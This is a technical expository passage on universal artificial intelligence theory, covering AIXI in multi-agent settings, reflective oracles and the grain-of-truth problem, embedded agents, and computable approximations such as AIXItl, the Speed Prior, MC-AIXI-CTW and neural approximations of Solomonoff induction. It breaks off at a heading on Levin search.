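AIXI loses its guarantees when it meets another AIXI. If two of them play a repeated game and see each other's moves, the second is part of the first's environment. AIXI's policy isn't computable, so in general this environment isn't either. Every proper measure in AIXI's environment class is computable, so the class excludes such an environment, and the theorems on prediction and on-policy value no longer apply. A nearly optimal version of the second agent causes the same problem, since in general it is only limit-computable.

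The two agents may still learn to predict each other. If the second AIXI happens to make the same move at every step, its moves form a computable sequence, which the first soon predicts. But the theory gives no way to tell when that will happen.

Adding the missing environment to the class may not solve the problem, because it changes the mixture. An agent that plans with the new mixture may act differently, so the new agent may again be missing from the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how two players who keep adding each other's latest strategy can repeat this process forever. Giving every program a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that plans over programs with that oracle needs a stronger one.

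### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. (In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε.)

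Their theorem requires each player's prior to give positive probability to what the other players actually do, a condition called the grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a small class of this kind. Each player earns 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The fixed step may be the first one, or there may be none. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player only decides when, if ever, to defect first. The best response to any beliefs about the class is therefore also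 a strategy in the class.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a player assigns probability w to an opponent who never defects first and 1 − w to one who defects from the start. Against the first opponent, cooperating is worth 2/3 and defecting is worth 0.4. Against the second, cooperating is worth 0.3 and defecting is worth 1/3. The player should therefore cooperate if w is above 1/9. If w is above 1/9 for both players, they cooperate forever, and if it is below 1/9 for both, they defect forever. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and each player comes to predict the other correctly.

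*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the property fails if tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class. After both players have defected, every strategy in the enlarged class defects. But a player who gives tit for tat a probability above 1/9 does better by cooperating once to restore cooperation, so that player's best strategy is outside the class.

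### What a reflective oracle is asked

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Like a halting oracle, a reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, but these programs may consult the same oracle. Each query specifies a program T that can flip coins, an input x and a fraction p, and the question is whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p.

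The oracle has to follow two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may answer either way, or at random with some fixed probability. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without output. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, and is free to choose in between. If T always outputs something, the oracle is free to choose only when p is exactly the probability of a 1.

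This freedom prevents the usual contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. (A program can obtain its own text by a standard construction.) Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program always outputs 0 if the answer is always yes, and always outputs 1 if it is always no. Every reflective oracle must instead answer yes with probability 1/2, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither rule applies.

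The oracle also removes two difficulties that AIXI has with computability. One is missing probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the oracle whose answers for each program and input switch from yes to no at a single threshold. In the example with 0.3 and 0.5, the threshold might be 0.42. A binary search over p finds this threshold to any precision, and we can treat it as the program's probability of outputting 1, which leaves 0.58 for 0. The oracle therefore turns every semimeasure into a true measure, although the choice of 0.42 is arbitrary.

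The other difficulty is ties between actions. To choose between α and β, an agent can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2,

where V is the optimal value after each action, and ask whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer in any way, and either action is optimal. One query therefore settles a comparison that an ordinary program might never finish.

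### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

Leike and colleagues define a class of environments from all programs that can flip coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle, which also fills in any missing probability. They prove that for any lower semicomputable prior over this class, the mixture is itself in the class and a Bayes-optimal policy can be computed using the oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind, which solves the grain-of-truth problem.

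The other main result is that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The proof gives a search procedure that, at stage k, writes a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs each program in those queries for k steps, using the table as the oracle, and checks whether any answer breaks the rules. If the table passes, the procedure extends it to the next query with finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier table. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some infinite sequence of tables passes. The table at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when.

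With this oracle, the class lies strictly between the computable measures and the limit-computable ones. Because it leaves out some limit-computable measures, it is consistent with Hutter's proof that no limit-computable mixture can dominate them all. An exactly Bayes-optimal agent for this class is limit-computable, whereas the known upper bound for exact AIXI is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

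The oracle is also weaker than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle, because the random answers remove too much information.

### Convergence to equilibrium

Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies to players who know which repeated game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the required class of strategies. They construct the class and find a strategy in it that dominates all the others. Each player can use this strategy as a model of every opponent, and the players then converge to play that resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed they did.

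In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random. Bayesian players with a discount γ close to 0 approach this behaviour, even though a Bayes-optimal agent never needs to randomize. They can randomize because the oracle may answer at random when two actions have the same value.

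Several earlier theorems suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar's results assume that for every randomized strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomized one takes with at least some minimum probability, but the new class lacks this property. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if a small random real number shifts the payoffs in matching pennies, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomize and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so it excludes almost all of these shifted versions.

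If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough for them to reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies, but now the players don't know the rules or that they have an opponent. The first player repeats α, α, β and the second always plays α, so the first wins two rounds out of three. Each could win every round by changing strategy. But their dogmatic priors make both expect a reward of 0 forever if they deviate, so neither does, and they never reach an equilibrium even though their beliefs include the truth.

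Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use it over the reflective class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response goes to 1. This holds in any computable multi-agent environment, including ones that aren't repeated games, and limit-computable agents can achieve it. The result follows from Thompson sampling's optimality in mean, which applies because each agent's environment belongs to the class. That environment consists of the game and the other agents, and it belongs to the class because Thompson sampling does.

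Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle can compute them to any precision. The usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) meet neither requirement. They sum to less than 1, so the agent could fail when it tries to draw an environment.

The result does not guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. Leike points out that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Agents may also lead each other into a trap, which neither the theorem nor optimality in mean rules out. And because the agents learn little about situations they haven't encountered, they may respond badly if one arises.

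All these proofs assume that every agent uses the same reflective oracle. Different oracles fill in missing probability and break ties differently, so agents with different oracles could have incompatible models of each other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for humans in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### When the agent is part of its environment

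A second AIXI is one example of a more general problem. The setup places AIXI outside its environment, so nothing that happens in the environment can alter its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. But a real machine's environment can damage or rewrite the machine's program.

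The simplest way to model the agent as part of the world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as evidence about which program is producing the history, whereas AIXI updates only on percepts. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as the reward. By dominance, AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the actions are. But they show that under the joint mixture, the probability of the correct percepts given the actions falls to zero for some incomputable sequence of actions. Joint AIXI would never become reliably confident that the reward will match its action.

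Normalising the joint mixture, so that its predictions for the next symbol sum to 1, restores learning in every deterministic computable environment, even with adversarially chosen actions. Since normalisation only redistributes missing probability, the agent is misled by a persistent expectation that the sequence may stop, not by the wrong reward. Whether normalisation also works in random environments is still an open question.

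The negative result covers only the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter examine this case because joint AIXI's policy is less computable than anything in its mixture, so no theorem guarantees that it can predict its own behaviour. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself.

They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated alternative. This agent is no less computable than the environments it considers, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as adversarial. But it still assumes unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

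### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also starts from a joint prediction of actions and percepts, but ensures that its hypothesis class contains the agent. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about other agents that resemble it.

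This matters most when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In standard game theory, a player should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice expects both to choose the same. It therefore compares a payoff of 2/3 for mutual cooperation with 1/3 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

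The agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. In the paper's example, two identical agents play repeatedly with γ = 0, so only the current round counts. Each starts by assigning probability 0.1 to facing an exact copy of itself and 0.9 to facing an agent whose strategy is drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

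Suppose the share of prior weight on strategies that would have defected in every round so far falls to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each round in which both defect is then evidence for a copy, since independent strategies would often have differed. After k such rounds, the probability of a copy is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 · mₖ),

where mₖ is that share. It is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If mₖ never falls below 1/9, they defect forever.

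A simplicity prior favours cooperation here, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But the result also depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, still recommends defection. The paper chooses the evidential rule partly because it makes new ways of cooperating possible, so the cooperative result isn't an independent argument for that rule.

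The paper proves that agents in a known repeated game converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's prior has a grain of truth and rules out no history. Each agent then plays a best response to its own beliefs, including any correlation it believes exists between its choice and the others', and its beliefs nearly match what happens. These beliefs can still be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be such equilibria.

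To obtain the grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to universes and proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions, for instance whether it gives the next bit a probability greater than p. The paper proves that such a mixture exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign missing probability to arbitrary outputs. But all agents have to share one prior, and each can make only a bounded number of queries per action, so it can plan a limited number of steps ahead but can't compute an optimal plan for an infinite future.

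An agent can partly compensate by using its self-model to predict what it will do after those steps. Self-AIXI uses its self-model similarly. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The original optimality proof for Self-AIXI also needs a condition on how the self-model performs after unusual actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures violate this condition, but proves convergence without it for agents that plan increasingly far ahead.

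## What is left of AIXI when it is made to run?

AIXI and the agents built on reflective oracles depend on calculations that no program can finish, but a working agent has to choose each action after a finite amount of computing. Researchers have tried limiting the programs an agent may consider, giving slow programs less weight, and shrinking the class of environments. More recently, they have trained neural networks to imitate the universal mixture.

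Every such agent gives something up. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments applies to all of them. (An agent that gets its random numbers from a program counts as deterministic here.)

### AIXItl: a contest between proven programs

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first tries limiting the mixture to environments whose programs have at most l bits and finish within t steps. Planning with this mixture takes about 2^l times as long as brute-force planning in one known environment. In chess, this approach only guarantees an agent better than players who search the game tree by brute force within time t, and Hutter points out that such players are very poor.

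His second construction, AIXItl, searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action in every cycle, together with a number that states how much reward the program will earn if it stays in control. A program could win this contest by exaggerating, so AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

1. Generate every string of up to L bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program's claims never exceed its true value under ξ. Keep the programs for which a proof turns up.
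2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the actual history for at most t steps. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Such a statement can be proved even though ξ is incomputable, because the proof only has to establish a lower bound. Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history, which is the same for every candidate, and the remaining quantity can be approximated from below. A program can therefore simulate some environments for a while, add up the weighted rewards it has found, and claim that sum as its value. With enough time, provable claims come arbitrarily close to the highest value any policy has.

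Hutter's theorem covers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most L bits. After any history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as any such program's claim.

This theorem is about the rewards that programs claim, which can differ from the rewards they earn. Suppose program p would earn 10 and claims 10 now, but in the next cycle it can only justify a claim of 3 within the time limit. Program q would earn 4 and claims 4 in both cycles. AIXItl follows p for one cycle and then switches to q, although staying with p would have earned more. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well without being able to justify it in time. He also notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started, which is hard in the middle of a chess game.

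The running time per cycle is of order t · 2^l. For l = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, so if each runs for t = 10⁶ steps, one cycle takes 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years to choose a single action, about three times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only as long as a dozen characters of text, and each additional bit doubles the time.

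The proof search runs only once, but it adds on the order of L² · 2^L steps, and Hutter expects L to be much larger than l. With L = 1,000, the search takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

AIXItl therefore keeps a weaker form of AIXI's generality. It is compared with every rival of limited size whose merits have a short enough proof. Hutter expects its behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but he doesn't prove it.

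### HSEARCH: the fastest provable algorithm

Hutter also applied proof search to problems with an exact specification, such as factoring a number. The resulting algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts from any program p* that solves the problem correctly, however slowly. It then divides its time between three tasks:

- searching for proofs that some other program always gives the same output as p* and for proofs of upper bounds on that program's running time;
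- calculating what those bounds amount to for the instance at hand;
- running the program with the lowest bound found so far.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, group HSEARCH with AIXItl as methods that are impractical in general.

The first two tasks need only a small share of the time. Apart from evaluating the time bounds, HSEARCH therefore takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest program that has the required proofs, plus a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the instance, so it becomes negligible for large enough instances.

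"Large enough" can be very large. Suppose p* takes 2ⁿ steps on an instance of size n, while a much better program takes n³ steps and the shortest proof about it has 1,000 bits. Searching all strings up to that length takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so HSEARCH gains nothing until n is about 1,000, when p* would also need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. HSEARCH is therefore no faster than p* on any instance it could feasibly solve. Bias-optimal search takes into account this constant, which asymptotic theory ignores.

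HSEARCH also can't turn AIXI into a working program, because it needs a correct program p* to start from, and no program computes AIXI's actions. At best it could speed up a computable version of AIXI.

### The Speed Prior and AIS

In Solomonoff's prior M, a program that runs for a billion years before printing its output gets the same weight as a program of the same length that finishes in a second. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, published in 2002, gives the slower program less weight.

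Its definition uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so each additional bit halves a program's time and each new phase doubles it. The prior is

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Sᵢ(x),

where Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that print a string beginning with x in phase i.

A program of ℓ bits that needs T steps to print x first succeeds around phase ℓ + log₂ T. It therefore contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/T to S(x), compared with 2^(−ℓ) to M(x). If two programs have equal length and one needs a million times as many steps, the slower one gets a millionth of the other's weight in S(x).

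This makes S computable. All phases after the n-th together contribute at most 2⁻ⁿ, so a program can stop after n phases with an error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The agent AIS uses AIXI's formula with S in place of ξ, the action-dependent counterpart of M. Over a finite horizon, AIS can calculate the expected reward of each action to any precision.

It is still very slow. A 30-bit program that needs a million steps doesn't succeed until phase 50, after about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, steps. Each additional bit in the program doubles that number. Genewein and colleagues still describe AIXI variants with a speed prior as impractical.

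Schmidhuber obtains a computable agent, AIS, by making a stronger assumption about the world. He assumes that a deterministic program computes everything the agent observes, and that the total prior probability of all data requiring more than n steps to compute is inversely proportional to n. This excludes true randomness and makes histories that are hard to compute unlikely. AIS is Bayes-optimal for this prior, so its performance depends on whether the assumption suits the environment.

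The effect on prediction follows from the weight 2^(−2ℓ)/T. For a sequence that an ℓ-bit program prints, the total surprise under S after n symbols is at most about

2ℓ + log₂ T(n),

where T(n) is the time the program needs for those symbols. Let ℓ be 100. If T(n) = n², the bound after a million symbols is 240 bits. Under M it would be about 100 bits, however long the sequence ran. The bound for S keeps growing, but so slowly that the share of badly predicted symbols goes to zero. If T(n) = 2ⁿ, the bound exceeds n bits and guarantees nothing, since guessing by coin flip does just as well.

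S also doesn't dominate a fair coin as M does, because a program that prints n random bits must contain them and so contributes only about 2^(−2n). *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) cites later work in which Daniel Filan and colleagues prove prediction guarantees for speed priors, again under assumptions about the source of the data.

### Context trees instead of programs

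MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues presented as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, lacks AIXI's universality. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, and it plans by sampling instead of exactly.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and the number it uses can depend on their values. In one test domain, rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. A tree that uses only the last round models this opponent exactly. Other trees use more rounds or none at all.

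There are 26 trees of depth at most 3, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. Veness and colleagues used depths between 32 and 96. At those depths there are too many trees to update separately, but context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over all of them recursively, with computation per bit proportional to the depth. Smaller trees start with more weight, so the mixture keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity.

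The planning half of AIXI is just as computationally demanding. In noughts and crosses, with 9 actions and 19,683 possible board observations, looking nine moves ahead in full means considering up to 3⁹⁹ combinations, or about 10⁴⁷. MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures instead. Each simulation descends through a tree of earlier simulations, favouring actions that have brought high rewards or that it has seldom tried. It draws percepts from the mixture, finishes with random actions up to the horizon, and uses the total reward to update the estimates along its path through the tree. The program updates the context trees during the simulation as if the percepts were real, then restores them afterwards. The plan can therefore account for what the agent would learn from an action.

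However, the horizon has to be short, and in the experiments it ranged from 2 to 12 steps. In the earlier two-action example, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead tries the uncertain action only if its weight is above 0.2. Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration, which AIXI was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

The agent first learned with frequent random actions. Veness and colleagues then switched off exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. These are the resources it needed for near-optimal play on a workstation of the time, with the scores it reached:

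| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
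| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens for the tiger, and it hears correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door without the tiger wins 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Extended Tiger adds a chair, and the agent must listen before it stands up. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the opponent plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. The agent can average at most 1/18 against this opponent, or about 0.056, which rounds to the score in the table.

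The rock-paper-scissors score is also the optimum. The best policy is to play scissors whenever the opponent is about to play at random. The average reward in these rounds is zero, but a third of the time the opponent wins with rock and then repeats it, so the agent can play paper and win the next round. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds, so the average reward is 0.25. To find this policy, the agent has to discover that losing to rock is useful. A simpler planner that evaluated only the next action, with random play afterwards, reached 0.20. In Extended Tiger, the same planner scored −0.97.

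In all eight domains, MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. But it needed a lot of training for such small games. It took half a million moves to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, because it started without even knowing which moves were legal.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. After 250,000 cycles it had learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the same agent to cope with real images or sound.

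Part of AIXI's prediction theorem survives in this smaller class. For any sequence of actions, the total expected squared error is at most

ln(1/w(ρ)) + D(μ‖ρ),

where ρ is any model in the mixture and D(μ‖ρ) measures how far ρ's predictions are from those of the true environment μ. If some small tree describes the environment exactly, the second term is zero. If every tree is a poor description, the bound is useless.

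The smaller class also allows a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem applies to a countable mixture of environments if their rules are fixed, depend only on a limited number of past steps, and let the agent recover from any mistake. Veness and colleagues concede that the argument isn't fully rigorous for their agent, because its trees have continuously adjustable probabilities and so form an uncountable class. The theorem also assumes exact planning over the agent's remaining life, but the experiments used a short horizon and forced exploration instead.

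### The same trees without planning

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tested a computable version of AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. This version also uses context trees, but it uses them to predict the return after each action, so it doesn't have to simulate futures. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each.

AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in all three domains for the same computing time. This comparison measures speed and is weak evidence of which agent learns more from the same experience, because AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000. Kim and Lee also gave MC-AIXI-CTW 200 simulations per action in the two games and, to save time, 40 in the grid. In 2011, MC-AIXI-CTW had needed 5,000 in rock-paper-scissors and 500 in the grid to play almost perfectly. Kim and Lee note that it can reach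 optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computing.

The proof that AIQI is strongly optimal to within ε doesn't cover these runs. It requires a grain of truth, which context trees of limited depth aren't guaranteed to provide. The proof also leaves a gap between the end of one recorded return and the start of the next, but the program omits this gap. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires returns over 66 steps in 1,000 gradations, while the experiments used 2 to 12 steps and 9 to 13 gradations.

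### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without representing any of its members. In the earlier lever example, the reward probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, with starting weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a network trains on many sequences, each from a lever drawn with these weights. When the first pull brings a reward, the second also does in about 65 per cent of cases. The network is trained to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual symbol. It does so here by predicting a second reward with probability 0.65, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. After training, the network's parameters can stay fixed because its predictions adapt to the sequence so far.

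Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Solomonoff's prior in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine, and trained networks to predict the output. Since some programs never halt, they limited program length, running time and output length. As these limits and the amount of data grow, the distribution of the training sequences converges to Solomonoff's. A network would converge to it as well if it could represent this distribution and training found it, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

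Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers also drew programs from a distribution that favours interesting ones, which raised their share by a factor of 137. They proved that this preserves universality as long as the distribution is computable and gives every program a positive probability. Using such a distribution amounts to choosing a different universal machine.

Larger networks predicted better, and large Transformers trained on program output also did well on other tasks. On sequences produced by random context trees, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network with an internal memory) matched context tree weighting, which is the optimal predictor for such data and can be computed exactly. They had learned to reproduce the kind of prediction method that Veness and colleagues programmed by hand. Networks can't be checked this way against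 the full universal mixture, because nobody can compute its exact predictions.

Genewein and colleagues extend the idea to language models. They regard training a large model to predict internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and suggest that adding explicit planning would follow AIXI's design. They also say that such theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that it is an open question how closely current agents match the ideal.

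### How much of the prediction theorem survives

A trained network only comes close to the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what this costs. Let η be the network's excess log loss in bits, compared with the exact mixture ξ, averaged over sequences drawn from ξ and added up over the whole sequence. In an environment of weight w, the total expected squared error is then at most about

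1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is essentially Solomonoff's bound, and the second is the error added by approximation. With w = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.01, the exact mixture has a total error of at most 14, while the bound for the network is about 11,500. The weight of a complex environment now matters exponentially more, because the second term contains 1/w instead of its logarithm.

Li and Teng show that a better proof wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose an environment always begins with a string to which the mixture gives probability 2⁻²⁰, and an altered predictor treats the 10,485 symbols after that string as coin flips. On average under the mixture, the alteration adds at most 0.01 bits of log loss, because the string almost never occurs. But this environment always produces the string, so each of the 10,485 predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of over 5,000. For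 the universal mixture, errors of this order are possible in infinitely many environments.

The average error is much smaller. When the environment is drawn from the same prior as in training, the approximation adds only about 0.7η to the expected error, or 0.007 in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this gap helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and can still fail badly in rare situations. The gap also supports adding synthetic data for rare but important tasks. If a group of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training distribution and the network later faces only those tasks, the added error can be of order 1,000η. Raising their share to a tenth reduces this to order 10η.

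A real network can't meet Li and Teng's condition for the full universal mixture on endless sequences. If it did, by their theorem its total error would be finite in every computable environment. But the network is a computable predictor, and by the earlier diagonal argument, every such predictor has some computable sequence on which its total error grows without bound. The condition can therefore hold only for sequences of limited length or for a smaller class of environments.

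### When the agent plans with the network

Planning makes the errors matter more, because the agent's choices determine which predictions it relies on. As Suwandi points out, a planner that searches for high predicted reward tends to pick courses of action whose reward the network overestimates. Training doesn't correct errors about actions that never appear in the training data.

Suwandi measures this by dividing how often the agent reaches a given history and action by how often the training policy did. Let κ be the highest such ratio. In the worst case, the loss from approximation rises from order η/w to order κη/w, so the effects of a rare environment and a rarely tried action can multiply. But if nothing the agent observes before a prediction distinguishes the environments, the rarity of the true one does not add to this loss.

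For planning, the relevant quantity is the value of a policy. Suppose that total returns lie between 0 and 1. If the ratio never exceeds c, the value predicted by the network differs from the value under the exact mixture by at most

√(ln 2 · c · η/2).

Suppose training used random choices between two actions, and the agent considers a policy that departs from random choice in one step. The ratio is then 2, and an η of 0.014 bits keeps the error below 0.1. If the policy plays α twenty times in a row, the ratio is 2²⁰, and the same guarantee requires η to be below 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits. To allow for policies that sometimes leave the well-covered region, Suwandi adds the probability of leaving it to the bound.

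A small error in estimated value can reverse the choice between two actions of nearly equal value. This lowers expected reward under the mixture only slightly, but the two actions may lead to very different results in a particular environment. An agent with a nearly perfect network can therefore come close to AIXI's average reward and still act quite differently from AIXI in its actual environment.

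## What is bias-optimal search?

The running-time guarantees of AIXItl and HSEARCH hold only up to a constant, which in both cases is too large for any real computer. Between 2002 and 2004, Schmidhuber developed an alternative standard that specifies what a search must achieve within any given amount of time. It applies to finding a program whose result can be checked, which is a narrower kind of problem than AIXI addresses.

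### Constants larger than the universe allows

Asymptotic theory describes how running time grows with problem size, ignoring constant factors. Suppose one algorithm takes 2⁵⁰⁰ · k steps on a problem of size k and another takes k² steps. The first is asymptotically faster, but it is slower on every problem smaller than 2⁵⁰⁰.

Schmidhuber argues that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe, and quotes Leonid Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." He cites a physical limit of about 10⁵¹ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the sun could have performed about 10⁹⁹ operations since the Big Bang. This falls short of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, by a factor of more than 10⁵¹.

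Additive constants, such as HSEARCH's, can be as bad as constant factors. Schmidhuber illustrates why constant factors matter with an Olympic 100-metre final, in which the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but still loses.

### The definition

In this theory, a problem is a test that outputs 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. For factoring, the test multiplies the proposed factors and compares the product with the original number. Before the search starts, the user chooses a probability distribution P over candidate programs, called the bias. It may favour short programs, for example, or programs that follow the grammar of some language.

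A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T, it solves every problem r that has a solution p with

t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) · T/n,

where t(p, r) is the time needed to create p, run it and test the result. If n = 1, the searcher is simply bias-optimal.

Each candidate has a share of the total time T equal to its probability. An n-bias-optimal searcher must solve the problem by time T if some solution needs at most 1/n of its share. For example, in a search of a million steps, a candidate with probability 1/1,000 has a share of 1,000 steps. If that candidate is a solution, a bias-optimal searcher (n = 1) must succeed when the candidate takes at most 1,000 steps, while an 8-bias-optimal searcher only has to succeed when it takes at most 125.

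When the tests have no work in common, no searcher can guarantee better than n = 1, because the shares already add up to the total time. Schmidhuber describes the definition as a pragmatic one that, unlike asymptotic optimality, "does not ignore huge constant slowdowns". Those slowdowns can still occur. For example, a solution with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ has a share of less than one step in any physically possible search.

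### Levin search

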